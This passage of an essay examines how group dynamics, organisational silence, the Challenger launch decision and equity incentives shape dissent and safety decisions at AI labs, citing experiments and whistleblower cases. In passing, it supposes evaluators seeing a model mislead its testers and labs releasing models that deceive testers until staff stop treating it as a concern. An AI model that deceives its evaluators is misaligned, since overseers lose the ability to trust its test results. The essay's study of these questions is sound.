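Part of the effect is a shift in the group's average that happens without any member becoming more extreme. In an example from Lamm and colleagues, four people hold positions of +5, +2, +1 and −2, which average +1.5. If the dissenter at −2 moves to 0 and the others stay put, the average rises to +2. A lab's leadership could likewise seem to grow more confident when only its one sceptic has softened.

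### What polarisation would do in a lab

Discussion should make people in a launch meeting keener to build if most of them already lean that way, and it should make worried researchers who talk among themselves more worried. In the closest experiment, from 1970, David Myers and George Bishop sorted high school students into more and less prejudiced groups and had them discuss race relations. According to Lamm and colleagues, the two kinds of group were about 4 points apart before the discussion, on a scale from −9 to +9, and 6.4 points apart afterwards. If a safety team and a product team seldom meet, their views could diverge in the same way without either team receiving new evidence.

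The direction in which discussion shifts a group depends on the question, however. Staff may agree that superintelligence is dangerous and also that their own company should be among those building it. Discussion should then strengthen both beliefs, leaving staff unusually frightened of superintelligence but also unusually determined to build it. From the outside, Anthropic looks rather like this, although Amodei's stated reasons could explain it without group psychology.

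A single discussion probably wouldn't change much. The French students moved by 5% and 8% of the length of the scale, which would change a launch decision only if it was already close. Groups at a lab meet every week for years, and the work of Brauer and colleagues suggests that repetition matters, but multiplying the effect found in an experiment by the number of meetings would overstate the total, because people run out of new arguments.

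Discussion can change attitudes much more when a group mixes people who disagree. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which researchers formed groups from two opposed camps. The camps moved a long way towards each other, and this shift was much larger than the ordinary polarisation that also occurred. They moved less on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard the arguments. Staff at an AI company have heard the standard arguments about superintelligence many times, so a meeting between a sceptic and someone worried about the risk may do little to change their general views. It might have more effect on a new question, such as how to interpret an odd evaluation result.

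### What one ally does

People mostly talked freely in the experiments so far, but Solomon Asch studied how they respond to a united majority. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he described asking 123 American college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a question people almost never get wrong when alone. Each student answered after several others who were secretly working for Asch and unanimously gave the wrong answer on most rounds. On those rounds, the students agreed with the majority 37% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

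Asch then gave the student an ally who answered correctly, which cut errors to about a quarter of their previous level. An ally who gave an even worse answer than the majority also reduced errors a great deal. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing anyone disagree. When an ally joined the majority halfway through, errors rose sharply again.

Macmillan's *Social Influence*, a textbook chapter, notes that later experiments have not always found as much conformity as Asch did. His students could clearly see the right answer, which nobody can do when forecasting how a future model will behave. Conformity could be stronger at a lab, because a researcher has more reason to think that nine intelligent colleagues know something she doesn't. Some of Asch's students told him afterwards that they had thought the majority was right, and others that they hadn't wanted to stand out. They had no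 careers at stake, so people can conform in this way without fearing for their jobs.

In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's objection makes others feel less need to object, whereas in Asch's experiments it made it easier for them to speak. An employee who objects and is overruled may therefore still make the next objection more likely, provided that her colleagues heard hers, which they would not if she sent it privately to a manager.

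### What only one person knows

A group can also make a bad choice when everyone is willing to talk. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom had clearly more good points than the others. When every member read the full description of all three, 83% of the groups chose him. In other groups, each member saw only a few of his good points, although the four members together had all of them. Only 18% of those groups chose him.

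Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The groups only needed to pool what they knew, but they spent their time discussing what everyone already knew. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information.

A fact is more likely to come up in a group when more members know it, even if nobody is afraid or hiding anything. Suppose each of five people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all five know has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^5), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Fear would widen the gap. Sunstein (2000) quotes an account of how group members become more reluctant to mention contrary information as a consensus starts to form.

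Evidence about a dangerous model could easily be scattered like this. One evaluator has seen the model mislead a tester twice, a second knows that the test environment was faulty for part of the week, and a third has noticed gaps in the logs. Each thinks her observation is minor. Together, the three observations mean that the reassuring test results can't be trusted, but the group spends its meeting discussing the benchmark scores, which everyone has read.

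Stasser and Titus's experiment complicates the case for a varied panel of reviewers. Basak and colleagues' model implies that different sources of information help when any one reviewer can stop a launch, but the experiment shows that different sources also make each reviewer's best evidence less likely to come up in discussion. A company that wants varied reviewers should therefore collect their findings in writing before they meet. Anthropic's Risk Reports do some of this, at least for findings that someone thought worth passing on to the drafters.

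### When the boss can see who said what

Whether reviewers share what they know may also depend on who is watching. In the reputation models described in the previous section, experts can become less frank when they are observed. Fehrler and Hughes (2018) tested a prediction of this kind in a laboratory in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. Their committee members had private evidence, more accurate for some than for others, and wanted an outside observer to think they were capable. They deliberated before voting.

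The experiment compared three levels of transparency, in which an observer could see only the committee's decision, the decision and the individual votes, or the decision, the votes and everything the members had said. Transparency made committees worse at combining their evidence, both in discussion and in voting, and sharply changed how often they reached the wrong decision. Participants were still more candid under transparency than the theory predicted, which suggests that people are somewhat less calculating than the model assumes.

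This might happen at a company too. A reviewer who says "I'm not sure what this result means" is often giving the most useful response they can, but is unlikely to impress the chief executive. The same is true of someone who changes their mind after listening to a colleague.

The US Federal Reserve created something close to a field test in 1993, when its interest-rate committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after a delay of several years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that less experienced members conformed more but also prepared better, and judged that the better preparation mattered more. Secrecy therefore has a drawback, because people who approve a launch carelessly don't have to answer for it if nobody can tell who approved it.

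A company could keep discussions confidential but record the final votes. Fehrler and Hughes found that visible votes also did harm, but a lab might accept some loss of frankness to know who was responsible.

### Groupthink

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, popularised the term "groupthink" in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which examined American foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that close-knit groups start to value agreement above making the right decision when they are under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who makes his preference known. Their members censor themselves, mistake silence for consent and stop questioning whether they are morally right.

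Many critics of the AI companies would think that description fits them, which is a reason to be careful with it. Janis knew how each decision had turned out before he looked for the symptoms. He compared the disasters with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, but a few chosen cases are only enough to suggest a theory, not to test it.

Later tests gave the least support to Janis's claim that close-knit groups are more prone to groupthink. Matie Flowers (1977) gave teams of students a problem to work on, under leaders who either stated a preferred solution early or encouraged discussion. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference. Carrie Leana (1985) found that close-knit teams censored themselves less than other teams, the opposite of what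 Janis predicted. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historical accounts of ten government decisions and found that the symptoms of groupthink were associated with faults in how the group was organised and led. Neither cohesion nor outside threat reliably predicted the symptoms.

Friendship may still affect how much risk people take. In Runyan's master's thesis, *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, groups of friends accepted riskier gambles than groups of strangers. But a riskier choice is not necessarily a worse one, and Janis's claim was about bad decisions.

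The part about leaders has held up better and is the easiest for a company to act on. For example, a chief executive can speak last in a meeting. This helps less if he has already published his opinion in long essays, as Amodei has, because everybody in the room knows what he thinks.

### From students to executives

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student who spent about an hour with people they would never have to see again, whereas executives at an AI company know their subject and one another and will be affected by the results. Some of these differences matter less than one might expect. Runyan found that groups took about as much risk with a real person's outcome as with a hypothetical one. He also found that groups giving advice took more risk than groups whose decision was binding. If that applies to labs, a review committee that can only recommend may be less careful than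 one that has to decide.

Polarisation also occurs among experienced professionals making serious decisions. David Schkade and Cass Sunstein found that US federal appeals judges, who have lifetime jobs and sit in panels of three, vote further towards their own party's side when both colleagues were appointed by the same party than when at least one was appointed by the other. Some judges may go along with their colleagues just to avoid the trouble of writing a dissent.

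The effects of money are harder to extrapolate. The students in Wallach and colleagues' experiment could win up to $15, about $160 today, were guaranteed at least $1.25, and risked none of their own money. Their position was therefore closer to holding stock options than to holding shares. They took a lot of risk when they decided jointly and shared the payoff, as management teams normally do. But an executive whose shares are worth many millions has a motive that the students didn't have. That motive probably affects the opinion she brings to a meeting far more than it affects how the meeting changes her opinion.

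The experiments don't explain those opening opinions. Researchers chose the participants, or assigned them to groups at random, and then measured the effect of discussion. At a company, years of hiring, resignations and share grants have settled most people's views before a discussion begins. An experiment that finds a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale doesn't show whether the group would have started at +1 or at −1 with different people in it.

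The stakes also differ in kind. A student who picks a question that is too hard loses a dollar or so and learns of the mistake within the hour. Executives who misjudge superintelligence risk would impose the loss on everyone else, perhaps years later and with no chance to try again. People might be much more careful when the loss is that large, or they might find it too remote to affect a decision about next month's release. Results from $1.50 questions can't show which.

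## Silence and overruled warnings in other organisations

Employees who keep quiet have more to lose by speaking up than the students in Asch's experiments did. Their manager influences their pay and their next project, they will see the same colleagues tomorrow, and the problem that worries them is real. Studies of working organisations observe people under these conditions, but researchers can't randomly assign them to companies where employees speak openly or companies where they are afraid to, and often have to rely on people's memories of their own behaviour.

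### What employees keep to themselves

Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that silence can spread through a whole organisation. In their theory, employees talk to each other, watch what happens to colleagues who object, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. A new employee can pick up this belief without ever having objected. They expected more silence where a few people at the top make the decisions, and where managers differ from their staff in age, sex or ethnicity.

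Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full-time while studying part-time for an MBA. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. A single occasion is a low bar, but only about half said they were generally comfortable raising problems at work, and almost a quarter said they were not comfortable at all.

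Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought that speaking up would change nothing, and eight worried about the effect on somebody else. Nine, fewer than a quarter of the group, feared losing their job or a promotion, the kinds of punishment that job protection is meant to prevent. Many gave more than one reason, and the numbers are too close for the ranking to mean much.

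Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labelled a troublemaker could do an employee lasting damage, even if no manager punishes her. Coworkers who have heard the label take her ordinary questions as attacks, leave her out of discussions and cooperate with her less. Her work then suffers, which seems to prove them right.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain their silence, so an anonymous poll probably wouldn't have ended it.

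Some interviewees could usually discuss a task or a project, but not wider concerns about the organisation. An AI researcher might likewise report a faulty evaluation without hesitation but never ask whether the company should be building superintelligence.

The sample was small, young and self-selected, since the students volunteered after hearing that the study was about speaking to superiors. Nobody checked whether their concerns were justified. However, a larger survey gave a similar result. According to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, *Industry Week* surveyed 845 line managers, and only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to speak openly.

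Some of the rules that keep people quiet were never taught by an employer. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company. In later surveys, they found that such beliefs were widespread and helped to predict silence, even after accounting for other explanations.

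*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary by From the pages, lists the five beliefs that the researchers measured. People assume that the boss identifies with whatever they want to criticise, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they mustn't go over the boss's head, that they mustn't embarrass the boss, and that speaking up will have bad consequences for them. The belief about solid data would rule out most of what anyone could say about superintelligence, since nobody has data on a system that doesn't exist yet. A sympathetic manager may not be able to change this if employees already hold the belief when they join.

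### Directors who each think they are alone

Outside directors sometimes keep quiet about their doubts, even though they don't work for the chief executive and are there partly to question the strategy. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) reports a survey of outside directors at medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how far their colleagues shared their doubts about its strategy. They were then less likely to raise those doubts, and the board was less likely to change course.

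The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the survey covered more than 200 companies, and gives an example from a Denver charity. One outspoken board member wanted the charity to run an illegal needle exchange. The others sat through months of meetings about it, and Mary Seawell, the vice-president, thought she was the only one who objected. When she finally voiced her objection, several colleagues quickly agreed. But the quarrel that followed began the charity's demise, so the members had some reason to avoid a confrontation.

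Westphal and Bednar found that the misjudgement was less common when directors were friends or had similar backgrounds. This agrees with Leana's experiment and contradicts Janis's theory that self-censorship happens in close-knit groups. Outsiders appointed to a company's board for their fresh views may therefore keep those views to themselves.

In a 1989 survey that Malenko cites, 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand, partly because they didn't want to seem incompetent or uninformed to their peers. One director, who had approved a controversial loan, explained that it was "hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect".

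Westphal and Bednar's finding concerns companies in trouble, whose directors can at least point to poor results. A director of a fast-growing AI company cannot do this, because her doubts are about what success will lead to. She may think it even less likely that colleagues celebrating this year's revenue share those doubts.

### The night before Challenger

The best-known case of a failed warning is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold, sealed these joints. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed what happened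 next from the participants' testimony.

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. When the forecast reached Thiokol's plant in Utah that afternoon, the engineer Robert Ebeling called a meeting, and his colleagues agreed this was far colder than anything they had data for. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, asked them to make sure engineers, not programme managers, made the decision.

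McDonald also alerted NASA by phone, which led to a conference call at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

The main teleconference began three hours later, with 34 people in three places, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past the first O-ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. He had inspected the parts himself. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then presented the company's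 recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by this, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning and asked Joe Kilminster, the head of Thiokol's booster programme, for his own recommendation. Kilminster stood by the company's engineers and said he couldn't recommend a launch. He then asked for five minutes to talk in private.

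The private discussion lasted half an hour. About ten engineers took part, along with Lund, Kilminster and two other managers. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, one of the engineers, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. Both stopped when they realised they weren't getting through. Boisjoly recalled that no other engineer kept arguing strongly against the launch, and that none spoke in favour of it.

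Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers conducted the final review themselves, without polling the engineers, and agreed to recommend the launch. Mason later testified that a reassuring fact had come up in the discussion, that O-rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed in tests. Kilminster went back on the line and read out the company's reasons for launching from a handwritten note.

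Lund testified that he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. In all his earlier dealings with Marshall, he said, Thiokol had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and he couldn't. He noticed the reversal only days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

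Lund needn't have changed his opinion of the danger. If he thought there was a 20% chance of disaster both before and after the break, he would have had to stop the launch under the old rule and allow it under the new one.

The people with the power to stop the launch didn't hear about any of this. Reinartz testified that he decided not to tell Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, who was one level above him. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, also knew of Thiokol's concern but said the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass it on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, also didn't know that the O-ring problem had led to a formal restriction on launches, which Mulloy had waived six times in a row. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything.

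That is easier for investigators to say after a disaster than it was for officials to judge the night before the launch. NASA officials told the Commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", and Reinartz still considered the discussion thorough and professional.

### Overruled, or used to the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a book about the decision in 1996, thought the trouble had begun years before it, whereas in the simplest version of the story managers overrode their engineers. She called it the "normalization of deviance", which *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises as an organisation gradually accepting a fault as normal because nothing visibly bad comes of it.

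Hot gas was never supposed to reach the O-rings. When it did and the shuttle still returned safely, managers at Marshall concluded that there was plenty of margin. According to the Commission, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

The engineers had partly accepted the damage too. Boisjoly had warned in writing that the company was in danger of "losing a flight", according to the Online Ethics Center. But his main chart at the teleconference also included his reasons for having been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions. Everybody on the call had got used to some damage, and they were arguing about how much more the cold would cause.

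Giving the engineers a veto would probably have saved Challenger. But on Vaughan's account, the next shuttle would have flown with the same faulty joint on a milder day, and the engineers would probably not have objected. A veto helps only if the people who hold it are still worried about the danger when they need to use it.

Both accounts can be true, but they don't cover everything. Ebeling had called the first meeting that afternoon, but he didn't confront the managers that night and said ten years later that he should have done more. Silence, a procedure in which objections were ignored, and a sincere belief that the risk was acceptable all contributed to the decision.

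NASA redesigned the joint after the accident, but its habits changed less. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators found that engineers worried about the wing had again had to prove there was a danger.

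### The warnings nobody investigates

Commissions investigate launches that end in disaster, but few people check whether an engineer objected the night before a successful launch. So nobody knows how often managers overrule a warning and turn out to be right.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 launch decisions. Managers overrule a warning in 200 of them, and two of those launches end in disaster. None of the other 800 do. Someone who reads only the accident reports will find an overruled warning behind every disaster, even though 99% of the overruled warnings were not followed by one. Heeding all 200 warnings would have caused 200 delays and prevented two disasters, which is worthwhile if a disaster does more than 100 times as much harm as a delay. The loss of a shuttle with seven people aboard almost certainly does, but accident reports alone don't contain the figures needed to work out this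 tradeoff.

The same bias helped hide the danger to Challenger. In the teleconference, people compared a cold flight and a warm flight that both had O-ring damage, and some concluded that temperature didn't matter. The Commission later published two graphs of damage against temperature, one showing only the flights with damage and the other all flights. The second graph makes the pattern clear, because the flights without damage took place in warm weather.

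One remedy is to study organisations that do dangerous work and rarely have accidents. Kroll and colleagues describe research on these "high-reliability organisations", which tend to investigate small irregularities and make clear who is accountable for each decision. This research has the opposite weakness, because a company with no accidents may be careful or merely lucky. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about safety research in general, that an accident proves something was unsafe but going without one doesn't prove the reverse.

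### From O-rings to superintelligence

Kroll and colleagues compare the AI industry with Challenger, Chernobyl, the Boeing 737 MAX and other failures, and find the same hazards, including constant haste, rewards for growth and a dislike of bad news. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. An AI company could similarly dismiss a worrying evaluation by deciding that the test was unrealistic. The habit is hard to spot because that conclusion would sometimes be correct.

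The Challenger disaster has been treated as proof that permission to dissent isn't enough. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, was free to object and did so repeatedly, but the company had never agreed in advance that an objection like his would stop a launch. Anthropic's staff are in a similar position under its July 2026 policy.

The comparison is weaker on AI than on past disasters. Kroll and colleagues list "safety review lacks veto power" as a feature of the industry, for example, but they don't trace a particular decision at a frontier lab as the Commission traced the decision to launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can, at least on paper, refuse to approve a model.

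They also reject applying these lessons to superintelligence, because they think worrying about hypothetical future systems draws attention away from the harm AI does now. One can disagree with them and still accept that the analogy is much less secure for future harms than for present ones.

Thiokol's engineers knew which part might fail and how. They had blackened grease from an earlier flight, and they would learn within minutes of launch whether they were right. Researchers who worry about superintelligence disagree about how it would escape control, and many of their colleagues doubt that it would. There are no accidents involving superintelligence to learn from. The engineers had trouble making their case even with physical evidence, so researchers without any can expect to do worse when executives ask for proof. But the lack of evidence also makes it harder to call an executive who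 overrules them reckless.

The engineers who asked NASA to delay the 1986 launch were also making a much smaller request. They wanted to wait for warmer weather, and no rival was going to launch a shuttle with the same faulty joint in the meantime. A researcher who asks a lab to wait until alignment is solved can't say how long that will take, and has to answer the argument that rivals will go ahead anyway.

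The comparison works better for small faults that people learn to live with. A lab may find that a model sometimes deceives its testers, release it anyway and see no serious harm. After several such releases, staff may stop treating deception as a reason for delay. They might be right that the behaviour is harmless in models of that kind, or they might be repeating NASA's mistake with a more capable model each time. People inside the company would not be able to tell which until something went wrong.

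Lund originally recommended staying within the range of temperatures at which the shuttle had already flown. NASA could have followed that rule and kept flying. A frontier lab's business is to build models more capable than any it has tested, so a similar rule would forbid every major advance.

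## What speaking out has cost AI lab employees

When Milliken and colleagues asked people why they had kept quiet at work, fewer than a quarter mentioned losing a job or a promotion. Those people had ordinary jobs, whereas staff at an AI lab can hold shares worth many times their salary, and they lose some of those shares if they resign or the company fires them. It is much harder to establish how often people have lost shares for speaking out, because the company and the person who left usually give different reasons for the departure.

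### Pay in shares

A company that pays in equity promises a new employee a set number of shares, or options to buy them at a fixed price. The grant vests, meaning the employee earns it gradually, usually over about four years. Often nothing vests at first. New staff at Anthropic wait six months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 after four months, so he left with no Anthropic shares. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

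Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. The company may occasionally arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company chooses the date and who can sell, so even former employees have a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI was planning a tender offer in November 2023 when its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and most of the staff threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the company's commercial prospects made their equity worth millions. The staff also had other reasons to threaten to quit, since the board had barely explained its decision.

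A public listing lets staff sell shares on the open market, though usually not all at once. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. OpenAI was still private at the start of December. Altman had said in September that its listing would have to wait until 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to list in 2027 but gave no date, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026), which quoted Reuters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the listing in the first half of that year.

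Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is about $44 million each, raised by a few very large holdings. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million, about 2,800 hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. The typical employee would therefore have more than $10 million on paper, some of it presumably unvested.

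Suppose an engineer is granted 48,000 shares that vest evenly over 48 months, and the share price stays at $83. After 18 months she owns 18,000 shares, worth about $1.5 million, and can expect another 30,000, worth about $2.5 million. Ignoring tax, she could lose the following amounts.

| What happens | What she loses |
|---|---|
| She resigns, or the company fires her | $2.5 million |
| She leaves, and the company also cancels her vested shares | $4.0 million |
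| She stays, but a scandal she starts cuts the share price by 10% | $0.4 million |

If a researcher would lose $2.5 million in shares on dismissal, and she thinks that criticising the company in public raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, her expected loss is about $125,000. Another lab might replace the lost shares with a grant of its own, in which case she would lose much less. Equity therefore does more to keep people in the industry than at one company, and a researcher who concludes that nobody should build superintelligence has the most to lose by acting on that conclusion.

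One employee can seldom move the share price, but if she did, a 10% fall would cost her colleagues about $23 billion in total, or $4.4 million each on average, and they might avoid her. It would also be hard to show that she caused the fall. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Anthropic's shares fell below $83 in premarket trading on the day that Axios published warnings from unnamed staff. But according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, investors had been worrying about AI shares and insider selling since the listing.

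Employees who plan to give their shares away still have a conflict of interest. Mint reported that Anthropic matches shares that staff pledge to charity. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested holdings, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. An employee who is worried about AI risk and plans to fund safety research therefore has a respectable reason to want the share price to stay high.

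An employee who has decided to speak out also can't quickly sell all their shares first. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the first sale. The rule is partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff, who can't rush to trade on what they hear, so employees may be better informed about risks.

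Money can also make people more willing to speak out, since someone who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to lose her job. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders face restrictions on selling for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If staff are staying quiet to protect their wealth, more of them should speak up or leave as those restrictions expire during 2027. Andrew Benson told CNN that Anthropic had lost very few people and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. However, staff may be staying simply because they like working there.

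### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company to keep their vested equity, which departing employees can normally keep, according to The Information. Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in Vox that month, reported that the agreement lasted for life and barred those who signed from acknowledging that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. His refusal put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers and campaigns for them. Kokotajlo first disclosed his decision on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk.

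The day after Piper's article, Altman admitted on X that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He wrote that the company had never used it and never would, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take back equity. He may have signed them without reading that part, but the signature makes his denial harder to accept. OpenAI dropped the provision and told former employees that it would not enforce their promises unless the agreement bound both sides.

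According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. That doesn't establish that the rest are still bound, since most people have no reason to announce their release. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cancelled any vested shares. But the threat could deter people from speaking out even if the company never carried it out, and Kokotajlo's refusal attracted attention partly because it was unusual.

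In July 2024, insiders separately complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to make staff ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators.

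Former employees are the best source on selection, but for years OpenAI's exit agreements gave them a large financial reason to say nothing. Their lack of public criticism before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

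They asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay
2. to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
3. to support open criticism and let staff voice concerns to the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

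A company would lose little by accepting the first promise. The fourth is much harder to accept, because an employee would judge whether the other channels had failed, and if the company disagreed, its secrets would already be public.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer was sympathetic but found the allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Such agreements could keep employees from describing rushed tests or broken promises. But a researcher can argue, without revealing company secrets, that nobody knows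 how to control superintelligence, so the agreements explain less of the silence on that subject.

### Why companies say they fired people

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the dangers of large language models, including bias and energy use. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication, and Google then pushed her out. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff the paper had arrived too late for proper review and had ignored relevant research. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, which Google didn't accept, and that she had resigned. Gebru said she had only offered to discuss a leaving date, and that Google fired her immediately over an email she had sent to colleagues.

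More than 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her, and members of Congress questioned Google about the case. In both accounts, the dispute began with research on risks, though the paper concerned harm from existing models, not superintelligence. The accounts differ on whether she lost her job because of what she wrote or how she argued for it. A company can easily blame an employee's conduct when the real reason was the research, and an employee can do the reverse.

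OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. He thought the real reason for his firing was a memo he had sent to board members criticising the company's security. OpenAI said that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds Aschenbrenner credible. Aschenbrenner admitted sharing the document, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI would have fired a less troublesome employee for doing so.

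Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all spoken out in public. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang had signed the July petition for a mechanism to slow development. A week before the firings, security officers inspected the researchers' personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

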